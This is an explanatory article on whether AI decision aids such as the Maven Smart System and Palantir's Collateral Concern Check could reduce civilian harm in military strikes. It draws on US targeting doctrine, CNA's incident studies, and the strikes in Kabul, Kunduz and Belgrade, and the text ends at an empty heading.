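# Could AI decision aids reduce civilian harm in military strikes, and what would it take?

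## How does a target become a strike, and where could an AI check fit?

AI decision aids in military targeting are programs that inform or advise the people who decide on a strike but leave the decision to them. Armed forces have adopted them mainly to find and rank targets. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of one such platform, the Maven Smart System, in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026 (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

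The same kind of software could also look for reasons not to strike, or to strike differently. It could warn a planner that a clinic stands next to the point of impact, or that nobody has confirmed a building's use for ten years. A step in the workflow with this purpose is a civilian-harm check. How much it can achieve depends a good deal on where in the workflow it comes, because an analyst filling in a database may have months, while a pilot over the target may have seconds.

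### The legal rules

Three rules of the law of war apply to every attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but all three rules appear in its main public manual on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object counts as one if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances change, a correct identification can become outdated. In the Joint Chiefs' example, a school becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it. It may stop being one once they leave.

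Proportionality limits what an attacker may do even to a lawful target. The civilian death, injury and damage the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula converts one into the other, so a commander has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

Article 57 of the protocol sets out precautions in attack, the practical duties that put the other two rules into effect. Planners must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians beforehand unless circumstances rule it out.

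Much of the argument about AI concerns the meaning of "feasible". Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, accepts that feasibility varies with circumstances but argues that a military cannot choose a fast AI-enabled method and then cite lack of time as its reason for skipping verification. When the U.S. Department of Defense added a section on verifying targets to its Law of War Manual, it instead emphasized that commanders may act at "the speed of relevance", on a good-faith reading of the information they have at the time. The two positions are compatible unless a commander could have learned more by waiting an hour.

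### A fixed target, step by step

US doctrine divides the work of a strike, such as one on a weapons depot at the edge of a town, into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of weapons and their effects, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The phases may overlap, and commanders may depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances.

The depot probably enters the system long before any war. The US military's regional headquarters, called combatant commands, keep databases of targets related to their war plans. When someone nominates the depot as a target, staff open an electronic target folder under an identification code. The folder's linked pages hold intelligence, planning and legal information about the site.

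During target development, analysts fill the folder. They start from the enemy system the depot belongs to, such as the supply of missiles to an air defence force, and work down to the single site and its parts. They assess how critical the depot is (how quickly its loss would hurt the enemy and how soon the enemy could replace it) and how vulnerable it is (how sturdy, dispersed and well defended). Nearly all of these questions concern what the enemy would lose. In discussing these factors, the Joint Chiefs mention effects on the civilian population once, when they say that planners may need more information about populated areas. When the folder meets an intermediate standard of detail, the depot moves to a list of candidate targets.

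At this stage the depot may go through target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current. A commander requests vetting for sites that have a high risk of being mischaracterised or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, and agencies across the US intelligence community respond. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the riskiest cases. The responses are not binding, and the commander keeps full authority to strike. Elsewhere, their manual describes planned targets as "properly vetted and validated", so a reader could easily think that the review always happens.

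During validation, a board or similar body confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). The depot then goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Planners also have to check the no-strike list, a database of sites protected from attack, such as hospitals and schools. Staff are supposed to update it continuously. If the enemy is using a listed building for military purposes, the commander must have it removed from the list before forces can lawfully strike it. A school missing from the list has the same legal protection as a listed one, but planners won't see it when they check the database.

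Specialists then match weapons to the depot and estimate their effects. As part of this work, trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate for each type of weapon under consideration, forecasting the harm that the strike may do to nearby civilians and civilian objects. They use a repeatable method that produces a casualty figure. The commander considers this figure when judging proportionality, but the Joint Chiefs rule out any decision based on numbers alone. If the expected damage exceeds the threshold for the region, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

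Legal review happens throughout the targeting process rather than at a single step. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and staff on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision.

The depot now competes with other targets. Staff merge all nominations into one prioritised list, draw a line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out, and submit the list to the commander, who can approve, reject or change it. The Joint Chiefs write that the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again before a decision to strike, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. The word "should" leaves this second review to the headquarters' discretion.

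Once the orders arrive, the unit plans its mission. During execution, the staff check that the depot still matters to the plan and that its coordinates are right. They also need positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the depot is a lawful military target. If the intelligence proves faulty, they must call off the attack. Afterwards, assessors report on the damage to the depot, the weapon's performance and any collateral damage, and recommend whether to strike again.

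### A strike planned in minutes

A missile launcher on a truck may never have appeared on any target list. For targets like this, US forces use dynamic targeting, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect the launcher, confirm what and where it is, and follow it. In the step the Joint Chiefs call "target", staff validate the target, take account of the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage, pick a weapon and get a decision. This one step includes reviews that took months or years for the depot, and the launcher may drive off at any moment. When a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, there is even less coordination and approval.

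The Joint Chiefs ask for the same rigour in both cases but accept that forces may know less about a fleeting target. In a major campaign, the commander may also accept a higher risk to civilians in order to respond faster, for example against weapons of mass destruction.

The two routes lead to different errors because information about the depot is plentiful but may be old, while information about the launcher is recent but limited. This difference shrinks when a headquarters approves fixed targets by the thousand, since the final check before a strike may last only minutes even though the target folder may have taken months to build.

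### Proposing targets and looking for reasons to hold back

Human Rights Watch sorts military AI by function into systems that act autonomously, coordinate forces, draw inferences from data, or recommend courses of action. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which classify people or objects, are examples of systems that draw inferences. For civilian harm, what the software is looking for matters at least as much as its function, and systems with the same function can look for different things.

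A proposing system searches for things to attack. A checking system may search the same imagery and records for evidence against a planned attack, and it succeeds when it finds something that people missed. A proposing system that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier creates a new danger, while a checking system that overlooks the bus adds no danger unless the planner takes the lack of a warning as clearance.

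One platform can both propose targets and check them for risk to civilians. An image classifier that detects launchers could, with other training data, detect playgrounds, and the screen that displays ranked targets could also show warnings. The drawback is that an error in shared data can affect both functions. If the database wrongly labels a building as a barracks, the system will propose it as a target, and a check that relies on the same label will miss the error.

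Human Rights Watch's briefing concentrates on the military uses of AI with the most direct and documented consequences for civilians, including software that assesses expected civilian harm. It warns that people who use AI to identify either targets or civilian harm may lack the time or information to judge for themselves, or may not take the time. For now, militaries deploy AI decision aids primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor.

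### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the US military's main AI-supported targeting platform. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage, and the data-analysis company Palantir later built the current system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used it, drawing partly on a presentation by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It identifies the unit in the best position to strike and suggests munitions and a direction of attack. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes.

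Part of this ability came from Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic that was added to the platform in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to OpenAI and other suppliers.

Every function Klare describes proposes something, and he mentions none that looks for reasons not to strike. That does not prove that Maven lacks one, but it indicates what its owners choose to advertise. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

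That story concerned a memo of 9 March 2026 in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable, long-term funding. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg also expected the status to allow rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. The memo set a deadline at the end of September, though news coverage often dates the new status to March. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as something Feinberg had directed. Pentagon leaders have also raised the possibility of merging Maven into a wider command-and-control program, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

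Maven's use has grown faster than the paperwork. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at the conference that Harper covered. Every US combatant command uses it, and it is spreading into logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical operational capability in June. Because Maven is so widely used, a check built into it could reach most American targeting staff at once, whether it helps or misleads them.

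It is unclear how many of the strikes in Iran Maven supported. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. It cites the Reuters story on Feinberg's memo, but the text that Free Malaysia Today reprinted refers only to thousands of strikes and gives neither the number nor the share. The White House count averages roughly one target every four minutes, day and night. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, but a check that covers every target has to keep up with their combined pace.

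### Where a check could act

The earliest point for an AI check is when an analyst creates or revisits a target's database entry. Software could compare the entry with recent imagery, maps and public records and flag a mismatch. Nobody is waiting to fire at this stage, so a person has time to investigate. The software would have to keep repeating the comparison, because an entry that was correct when written can become outdated. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US cruise missile hit on 28 February 2026, for example, had once been part of a military base.

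The Joint Chiefs keep the review at vetting optional because analysts are in short supply, and software could ease that shortage. It could screen every candidate target for possible mischaracterisation or dual use, which are already the grounds for requesting a review, and pass the doubtful ones to analysts. This would help only if enough analysts remain to review those targets, and if commanders heed the analysts' responses, which they are free to ignore.

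Planners can use the collateral damage estimate to change a strike without stopping it. Software could add information on the pattern of life, the routine that analysts observe at a place and use to judge who is there and when. A planner who learns that the street outside a target depot is crowded at noon can pick another hour or a smaller weapon. But the estimate assumes that the target has been identified correctly, so if the depot is really a clinic, the forecast may cover harm to the neighbours but leave out the patients.

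Just before a weapon is released, live sensors can show things that aren't in the target folder, such as a family walking up to the gate. Strikes on both fixed and fleeting targets pass through this stage, and a late warning carries legal weight because of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. But this stage also allows the least time, and a crew may be unable to confirm or dismiss a doubtful alert before the opportunity to strike passes.

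After the strike, software could compare the harm assessors find with the harm planners forecast, and search the database for other entries based on the same faulty source. Maven can already turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes, so corrections would have to reach the database before the next list comes out.

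## What causes civilian deaths in strikes, and which causes could software catch?

The best place for a check depends on what usually goes wrong. Much of the public evidence comes from CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses. Its analysts first studied friendly fire, reconstructing incidents from investigation reports, combat-system data and press coverage, and later applied the same method to civilian deaths. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 of the civilian incidents, from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere, to look for causes that AI could address.

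CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that every incident involved at least one of twelve pathways to harm, and that AI could at least partly mitigate all twelve. This finding doesn't establish how many lives the software would save.

### Misidentification and collateral damage

Civilian deaths in strikes have two main causes. In misidentification, forces attack civilians they believe are a military target. In collateral damage, they attack a real military target and harm civilians nearby.

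Some misidentifications start when forces misperceive how people look or behave. In one example from CNA (2018), forces in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Others are misassociations, in which forces attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong people. For example, a drone crew may lose track of a fighter's car and unknowingly follow a civilian's.

Commanders sometimes foresee civilian deaths as collateral damage and judge them proportionate, but in most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, they had not expected any. Planners may overlook people inside a building, people may move in after the collateral damage estimate, or someone may walk into view just as the crew fires. The weapon may also miss, damage more than planners expected, or set off explosives stored at the target.

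Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan assumed that civilian harm was collateral damage and tried to reduce it on that basis, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA's analysts found that about half the incidents were misidentifications, which a smaller bomb or a better casualty estimate does little to prevent.

### How common is each cause?

In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan obtained the files by suing the Defense Department. The article also gives figures from the New York Times, which compared the cases the military had accepted as credible with what its reporters found at the strike sites.

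| Cause | In the military's files | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of cases; nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth of cases; slightly less of the casualties | 37% of cases; nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Civilian entered after the weapon's release | More than half of cases; 10% of casualties | – |

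The causes overlap. In March 2017 a US strike on two snipers in the al-Jadida district of Mosul set off explosives inside the building and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. The military didn't know that either the explosives or the civilians were there.

Misidentification is four times as common at the visited sites as in the files. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* summarises an explanation from two members of the group that reviewed civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2018: military personnel generally do not realise when they misidentify a target. The strike video shows a person who walks into the frame, but not a mistaken belief about who lived in a house. A developer who relied on the military's files would therefore build a detector for late arrivals first, even though they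 account for only a tenth of the casualties that the military acknowledges.

CNA's sample is also limited because most of the incidents come from US and allied operations against insurgents and terrorist groups, and most were accidents. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, expect commanders in a war against a comparable military to foresee civilian deaths more often and accept them as proportionate. They also expect enemies to disrupt communications that US forces could rely on in Afghanistan. They still see some overlap between the two kinds of war, because friendly fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a major conventional campaign, involved similar breakdowns in communication.

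They also found that incidents usually result from several failures at once, so a check that catches one of them may be enough to prevent harm. But software that detects civilians helps only if its alert reaches the person directing the strike. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, an analyst watching drone video noticed at least one child with a convoy. The drone crew received this information, but the commander on the ground did not, and he directed a helicopter attack that killed 27 civilians.

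### Four proposed applications

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four applications as starting points. The first would watch the area around a target and warn of people arriving late. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which hides anyone approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out again before they fired. If a camera is recording the wide view, software could monitor it while the operator concentrates on the target. When US forces struck a high-value target at a funeral in Mosul, both aircraft had zoomed in on him, and two civilians died. The reviewers recommended adding another surveillance aircraft, but drones were scarce during that campaign.

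A second application would compare the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate with new imagery taken shortly before the strike. Extra vehicles outside a building, for example, may mean people have moved in. This comparison can help catch outdated estimates, but it can't reveal people who were indoors the whole time. During the fighting in Iraq, the coalition and its partners told residents to shelter at home, which made them harder to detect from the air.

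The third would warn when a crew is no longer following the vehicle it started with. This closely matches the misassociation pathway, and the task is narrow enough for software to attempt.

The fourth would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, which operators can miss, especially in infrared images, where colours are hard to distinguish. It would catch some cases where forces have mistaken a hospital for a military building. The Australian military has tried the idea in field experiments.

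None of the four would predict secondary explosions, and none directly addresses misperceived behaviour, which made the girls with sickles look like fighters. For the second problem, Lewis and Ilachinski propose a civilian pattern of life. Analysts already note when a person visits suspected enemy locations, but have no equivalent process for visits to places that suggest the person is harmless. Software could compile those visits and show them next to the evidence of a threat.

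This argument is only about what is plausible, because Lewis and Ilachinski matched AI techniques to protective measures using their own judgement and did not measure how many of the 2,000 incidents any application would have prevented.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

They did try their ideas on one case, a US drone strike during the evacuation of Kabul. Days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport. A strike cell, the team that selects and directs strikes, was working from a base in Qatar to find the next attacker, according to Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the cell had intelligence that attackers would use a Toyota Corolla.

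The cell found a white Corolla and followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He stopped at a house that analysts suspected was a safe house of ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and handed over a black bag. The car carried containers that analysts thought might hold explosives. Hathaway and Khan add that the team treated other ordinary acts as signs of a plot: someone loaded a package "gingerly", the car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened a gate and shut it behind the car.

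Other observations suggested that Ahmadi was not an ISIS-K operative. He spent several hours at the aid organisation's building, but the people deciding on the strike did not recognise what the building was. He also visited a police station under Taliban control. Lewis and colleagues note that an ISIS-K operative was unlikely to go there, because ISIS-K and the Taliban were enemies.

The drone fired after Ahmadi had pulled in at his family's home, as relatives were moving towards the car. According to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in conflict, the missile killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest two years old. The military at first considered the strike a success.

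Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he weighed the evidence.

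One finding especially relevant to software is that the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said stressed that he had weeks to study the material, while the strike cell had only hours.

For hurried self-defence strikes, he recommended placing a "red team" with the strike cell, meaning someone whose job is to question its conclusions. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes his example, in which this person points out that an activity that looks nefarious "could also be very benign".

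An earlier case shows the limits of this remedy. In March 2016, planners reviewed a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of Mosul, where surveillance footage showed ten children playing. They classed the children as passers-by and concluded that striking at night would reduce the danger to them. One participant objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead, and the Times later found that it had killed 21 civilians.

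Said also repeatedly warned against generalising from Kabul, calling the strike "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and faults the methods behind the whole drone programme. The files from Iraq support Just Security. In Mosul in 2015, targeting staff saw men open and close a gate for arriving vehicles and took it as a sign that the Islamic State controlled access to the site. They saw no weapons but discounted this because the group usually hid them. The strike hit two family homes and killed four civilians.

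### Could software have interrupted the Kabul strike?

Lewis and Ilachinski think an alert about civilians entering the area might have given the decision-makers more time, particularly if it triggered an automatic pause. This is plausible because a child was visible two minutes beforehand. But detection would have been difficult. The inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*), and software needs a usable image as much as an analyst does. In Ramadi in 2015, a military team saw a "heavy object" being dragged into a building. A later review identified the object as a person the size of a child.

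Even a perfect alert of this kind would not have corrected the main error, which was the team's belief that Ahmadi was a bomber. The team might have waited for him to drive away from the children before firing, or it might have fired anyway, judging that an attack on the crowded airport would kill more people.

Software that recognised the suspect's civilian pattern of life could have addressed the main error. If the aid organisation's address had been in a database, the software could have alerted the team, hours before the strike, that the suspect was spending the day at a US-funded charity. Lewis and colleagues believe that recognising this might have averted the strike. The team could still have dismissed the charity as cover for an attacker, since it had already interpreted a gate and a bag as suspicious. But the alert would have come early enough for someone to telephone the charity.

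The warning about swapped vehicles would probably have been useless or even harmful. As far as the published accounts show, the drone followed the same car all day, and the mistake was linking that car to the intelligence. A message confirming that the crew was still tracking the same vehicle would have been accurate and could have made the team more confident.

Lewis and Ilachinski worked from press reports while the military was still investigating, and they did not run software on the footage. According to a report carried by The Truth International, Said found that better communication between the decision-makers and their support staff might have raised more doubts but might still not have prevented the strike.

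### Causes that software cannot reach

Some strikes go ahead after people have seen signs that civilians are at risk. In early 2017, US planners were about to strike a house in Iraq that they believed was sleeping quarters for Islamic State fighters. Then someone spotted three children on the roof. The planners added the children to the casualty estimate, but they also relabelled the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that they could strike without a higher authority's review despite the expected harm. The strike went ahead. The planners already knew about the children, so a software alert would have given them no new information.

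Hathaway and Khan question how the military weighed the expected harm in strikes that caused at least a quarter of all casualties in the files. Even with a more accurate forecast, the commander would still have to weigh that harm.

Software also can't prevent civilian deaths that result from permissive rules. The Soufan Center describes new US rules under which troops no longer had to be in contact with enemy forces before opening fire. Software that checks compliance would not flag a strike that the rules allow. Nor would it stop deliberate attacks on civilians, which CNA's study of accidents does not cover. An attacker who wants to hit a hospital could use a symbol detector to find one.

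In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that causes like these matter most. She says that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth scrapped policies and positions meant to protect civilians, that tolerance for civilian casualties grew as a result, and that this led to the deaths of the schoolgirls in Minab. She wrote before the investigation of that strike had finished, so the link to Minab is an inference. Her broader point fits the Iraqi cases, in which officials had the relevant information and went ahead.

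Changes in orders can save lives without new software. After CNA's analysts identified patterns in the Afghan incidents in 2009, the international force revised its directive on air strikes and its guidance for checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall. CNA was evaluating the results of its own advice, and other conditions in the war were also changing, but the episode suggests that commanders can address some of these causes directly.

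## Can software flag hospitals, schools and other protected sites?

Software can check whether a planned strike would fall on or near a known hospital just by comparing coordinates, without any judgement about how people behave. US targeting systems already do this. Getting the data right is harder, because the comparison finds a site only if someone has recorded it in the right place and under the right label.

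### How the no-strike list works

The most detailed public account of the US list is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Defense Daily reports that a later version is classified, so some details may have changed.

Each regional combatant command keeps the lists for its region. The entries are in a shared intelligence database that gives every facility a code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital. To start a list for a country, staff query the database for a core set of codes, which covers medical facilities, civilian schools, refugee camps, dams, embassies, religious sites and a few other types. The command can then add more. If the database wrongly codes a school as a barracks, the query will leave it off the list, even if its coordinates are correct.

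Other agencies, allies and aid organisations can propose sites. They can use a web portal, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to expect information by fax, telephone, email and personal visit as well. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises the approval of entries and looks for errors, such as duplicate records or coordinates that mark only the centre of a city. If a site is at risk, a command may list it before anyone has verified it.

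Analysts can't survey a whole country at once. If a target list exists, they use it to decide where to look for protected sites. Otherwise they may have to go by geography, which in urban areas means starting with the capital and leaving towns of under 20,000 people until last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cautioned in an earlier edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), that records for countries outside the intelligence agencies' priorities might be less detailed.

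Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack, but even the latest list may be old. The 2015 rules ask for imagery no more than 90 days old for a collateral damage estimate, or 180 days if nothing seems to have changed, but explicitly set no such limit for the databases. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon from 2024, said it was well known there that the list was out of date. In the Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, he added that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut his office. WYSU (2026) reports that the civilian harm teams, which help draw up the lists, were cut by 90 percent.

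Only the regional commander or a designated representative may change a site's status, and the command must record the time and the reason. Staff keep the site's original code in the database and add a second, "hostile" code. The command may strike the site while the second code is in place. Forces can skip this paperwork if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the building.

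If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months, commands should work with analysts to delete the protected entry and leave only the military one. Deleting the entry could disable a software check, because the software could no longer show a planner that the barracks used to be a school.

### The Collateral Concern Check

Two Palantir engineers described the company's version of this check, the Collateral Concern Check, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. It looks for civilian sites within a set distance of the proposed target and always searches the no-strike list. The customer chooses the distance, any other data sets to search, and how many times the check runs during targeting.

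These settings largely determine what the check can find. Doubling the radius quadruples the area searched, so in an evenly built-up city the search returns about four times as many sites. The search may miss a hospital that the blast would reach if the radius is too small. If it is too large, almost every urban target may return a clinic or school, and planners may stop reading the results. The number of checks matters too, because a single search during planning can't find a clinic that opens a month later. A second search before launch will find it only if someone has added it to the data by then.

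The search runs inside Target Workbench, Palantir's application for managing targets. Palantir advertises that it connects to no-strike lists and can warn users about ageing intelligence. These claims come from the vendor, and the engineers gave the magazine no figures on how often the search finds a site that planners had missed.

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces such tools but would not use them in a war with China. He expects thousands of targets a day there, with the most valuable ones in deep bunkers away from civilians. The campaign in Iran was also large and fast, but the places it hit were not all away from civilians. Strikes on the first day hit the school in Minab, where Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead.

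### What AI adds

A radial search doesn't require AI. Palantir argues that AI is worth adding because much of the information about civilians is never entered in a database. It is in aid agencies' reports, news photographs, videos and social media posts, which are too numerous to review by hand at the pace of targeting. According to the engineers, optional AI tools in Target Workbench scan this material for signs of civilians or civilian buildings. The user confirms or rejects each finding, and later checks can include the confirmed ones.

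If an aid agency reports that a clinic has moved into a school north of the river, the software has to recognise that this is a new site, work out which school the agency means, and notice whether a later report supersedes it. If it picks the wrong school, the protection goes to the wrong building. The user who confirms the finding is supposed to catch such mistakes, but checking takes time. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) write in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a brief for the Norwegian Refugee Council, that AI already generates targets faster than people can validate them.

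AI could also look for protective emblems in imagery, as CNA's analysts proposed, but in infrared it may have as little colour information as a person does. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part of the emblem over a black primer so that infrared instruments can detect it. But most schools carry no protective emblem, and a hospital doesn't lose its protection by not displaying one. Software that treats an emblem as a reason to stop therefore can't treat the absence of one as permission to continue.

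### Belgrade and Kunduz

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that July that the location used for the headquarters came from a badly flawed method for placing a street address on a map. Checking the no-strike data should have exposed the mistake, but none of the databases reviewers used had the embassy's correct location, even though it had moved in 1996 and American diplomats had visited the new building. The Chinese government rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident.

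A radial search of those databases would have found nothing at the point of impact. Software that also read diplomatic directories or local telephone books might have found the new address, and the conflict with the old one would have given someone a reason to investigate. Extracting sites from ordinary documents is most useful when, as here, the information is public but nobody has entered it in a database.

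On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran the hospital, had already sent its coordinates to the US military, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

The military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and that an equipment failure then cut off electronic messages to the aircraft. Their target was an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had reportedly taken over. When the targeting system pointed to an open field, the crew chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. About a minute before firing, they gave their headquarters the building's coordinates. Staff there had access to the list but did not notice that the building was on it. CNA attributes the mistake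 partly to analysts looking mainly for signs of a threat when they judge a pattern of life.

Software at the headquarters could have found the match in seconds, and someone might have radioed the crew in time. Kunduz is therefore one of the strongest arguments for an automatic check, but only if the check runs on the building the crew is aiming at. The original request gave the coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, several hundred metres from the hospital, so a search around them would have flagged the hospital only if the radius was large enough. An emblem detector trained on red crosses and red crescents might not have helped either, because the hospital's roof was marked with MSF flags.

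### Information from aid organisations

MSF's message to the military was an example of humanitarian notification, in which aid organisations voluntarily tell the warring parties where they work and travel. The United Nations has run such a system in Syria since 2014. Organisations email a form to a UN office, which forwards the information to the parties without verifying it. CNA found that procedures differ from war to war, the systems are often incompatible, and reports arrive late or in duplicate. Aid organisations also have little idea who sees their information.

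In February 2023 CNA described a remedy that USAID, the US government's aid agency, was developing. The Human Security Information System would let organisations update their own entries in a standard format that military systems can import. It would store the entries on a blockchain, a shared record in which nobody can secretly alter earlier entries. People could then check afterwards who had reported a hospital and when, but the blockchain would not correct wrong coordinates. The US government has since closed USAID, so the project has lost its original sponsor.

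A more ambitious proposal would give aid organisations a direct interface to the AI systems that militaries use for surveillance. The software would verify the sender's identity with credentials issued in advance, then check the reported location against satellite imagery, public photographs and intercepted calls. It would also confirm to the sender that the military had received and checked the entry. In Kunduz, this could have shown MSF that its hospital was on the list, but not that the crew had taken off without the list.

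Aid organisations depend on being seen as neutral, and a live connection to one side's surveillance network could damage that reputation. The locations they share can also help an attacker who wants to hit hospitals. Aircraft in Syria bombed several sites whose locations organisations had shared through the UN. A UN inquiry in 2020 found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible in several of the cases it examined. The connection would also expose military systems to hackers and false data.

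### Sites that are partly or temporarily military

A match on the no-strike list shows how someone classified a building, but the building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. A hospital loses protection only after the attacker gives a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning goes unheeded. Software can remind a planner to give the warning, but imagery seldom shows what is happening inside a ward or a classroom.

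Hegseth alleged in March 2026 that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Even if this was true of some buildings, it would not justify removing others from the list, because the duty to verify targets, which Human Rights Watch (2026) cited after the Minab strike, would still apply to each one. A school also does not become a target because it is next to a base. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require separate records for protected sites inside military installations and tell staff to assume those sites are civilian unless someone confirms otherwise. Software can therefore flag a protected site inside a base, provided analysts have entered it in the database separately from the base.

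Some sites serve both soldiers and civilians. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies a military facility as well as homes, hospitals and water pumps. Under the US rules, commanders decide whether such a site has lost its protection. McAvoy and colleagues argue that some militaries classify too many civilian objects as military, for example because the objects help to sustain the enemy's war effort. The Joint Chiefs' instruction allows this, because it withholds protection from objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-sustaining capability". A check that relies on the commander's classification can't detect an error in it.

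An adversary could also abuse the system by registering a weapons store as a clinic or painting a red cross on its roof. Software that collects sites from social media is especially easy to deceive, because anyone can post an AI-generated photograph of a ward full of patients. Listing sites at risk before verifying them still makes sense. Patients may die if a real clinic is left off the list, which is worse than a false entry that might delay a strike or spare a depot. But each false entry that comes to light gives commanders a reason to distrust the genuine ones, and errors in the Syrian submissions have already caused such distrust.

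### When the search finds nothing

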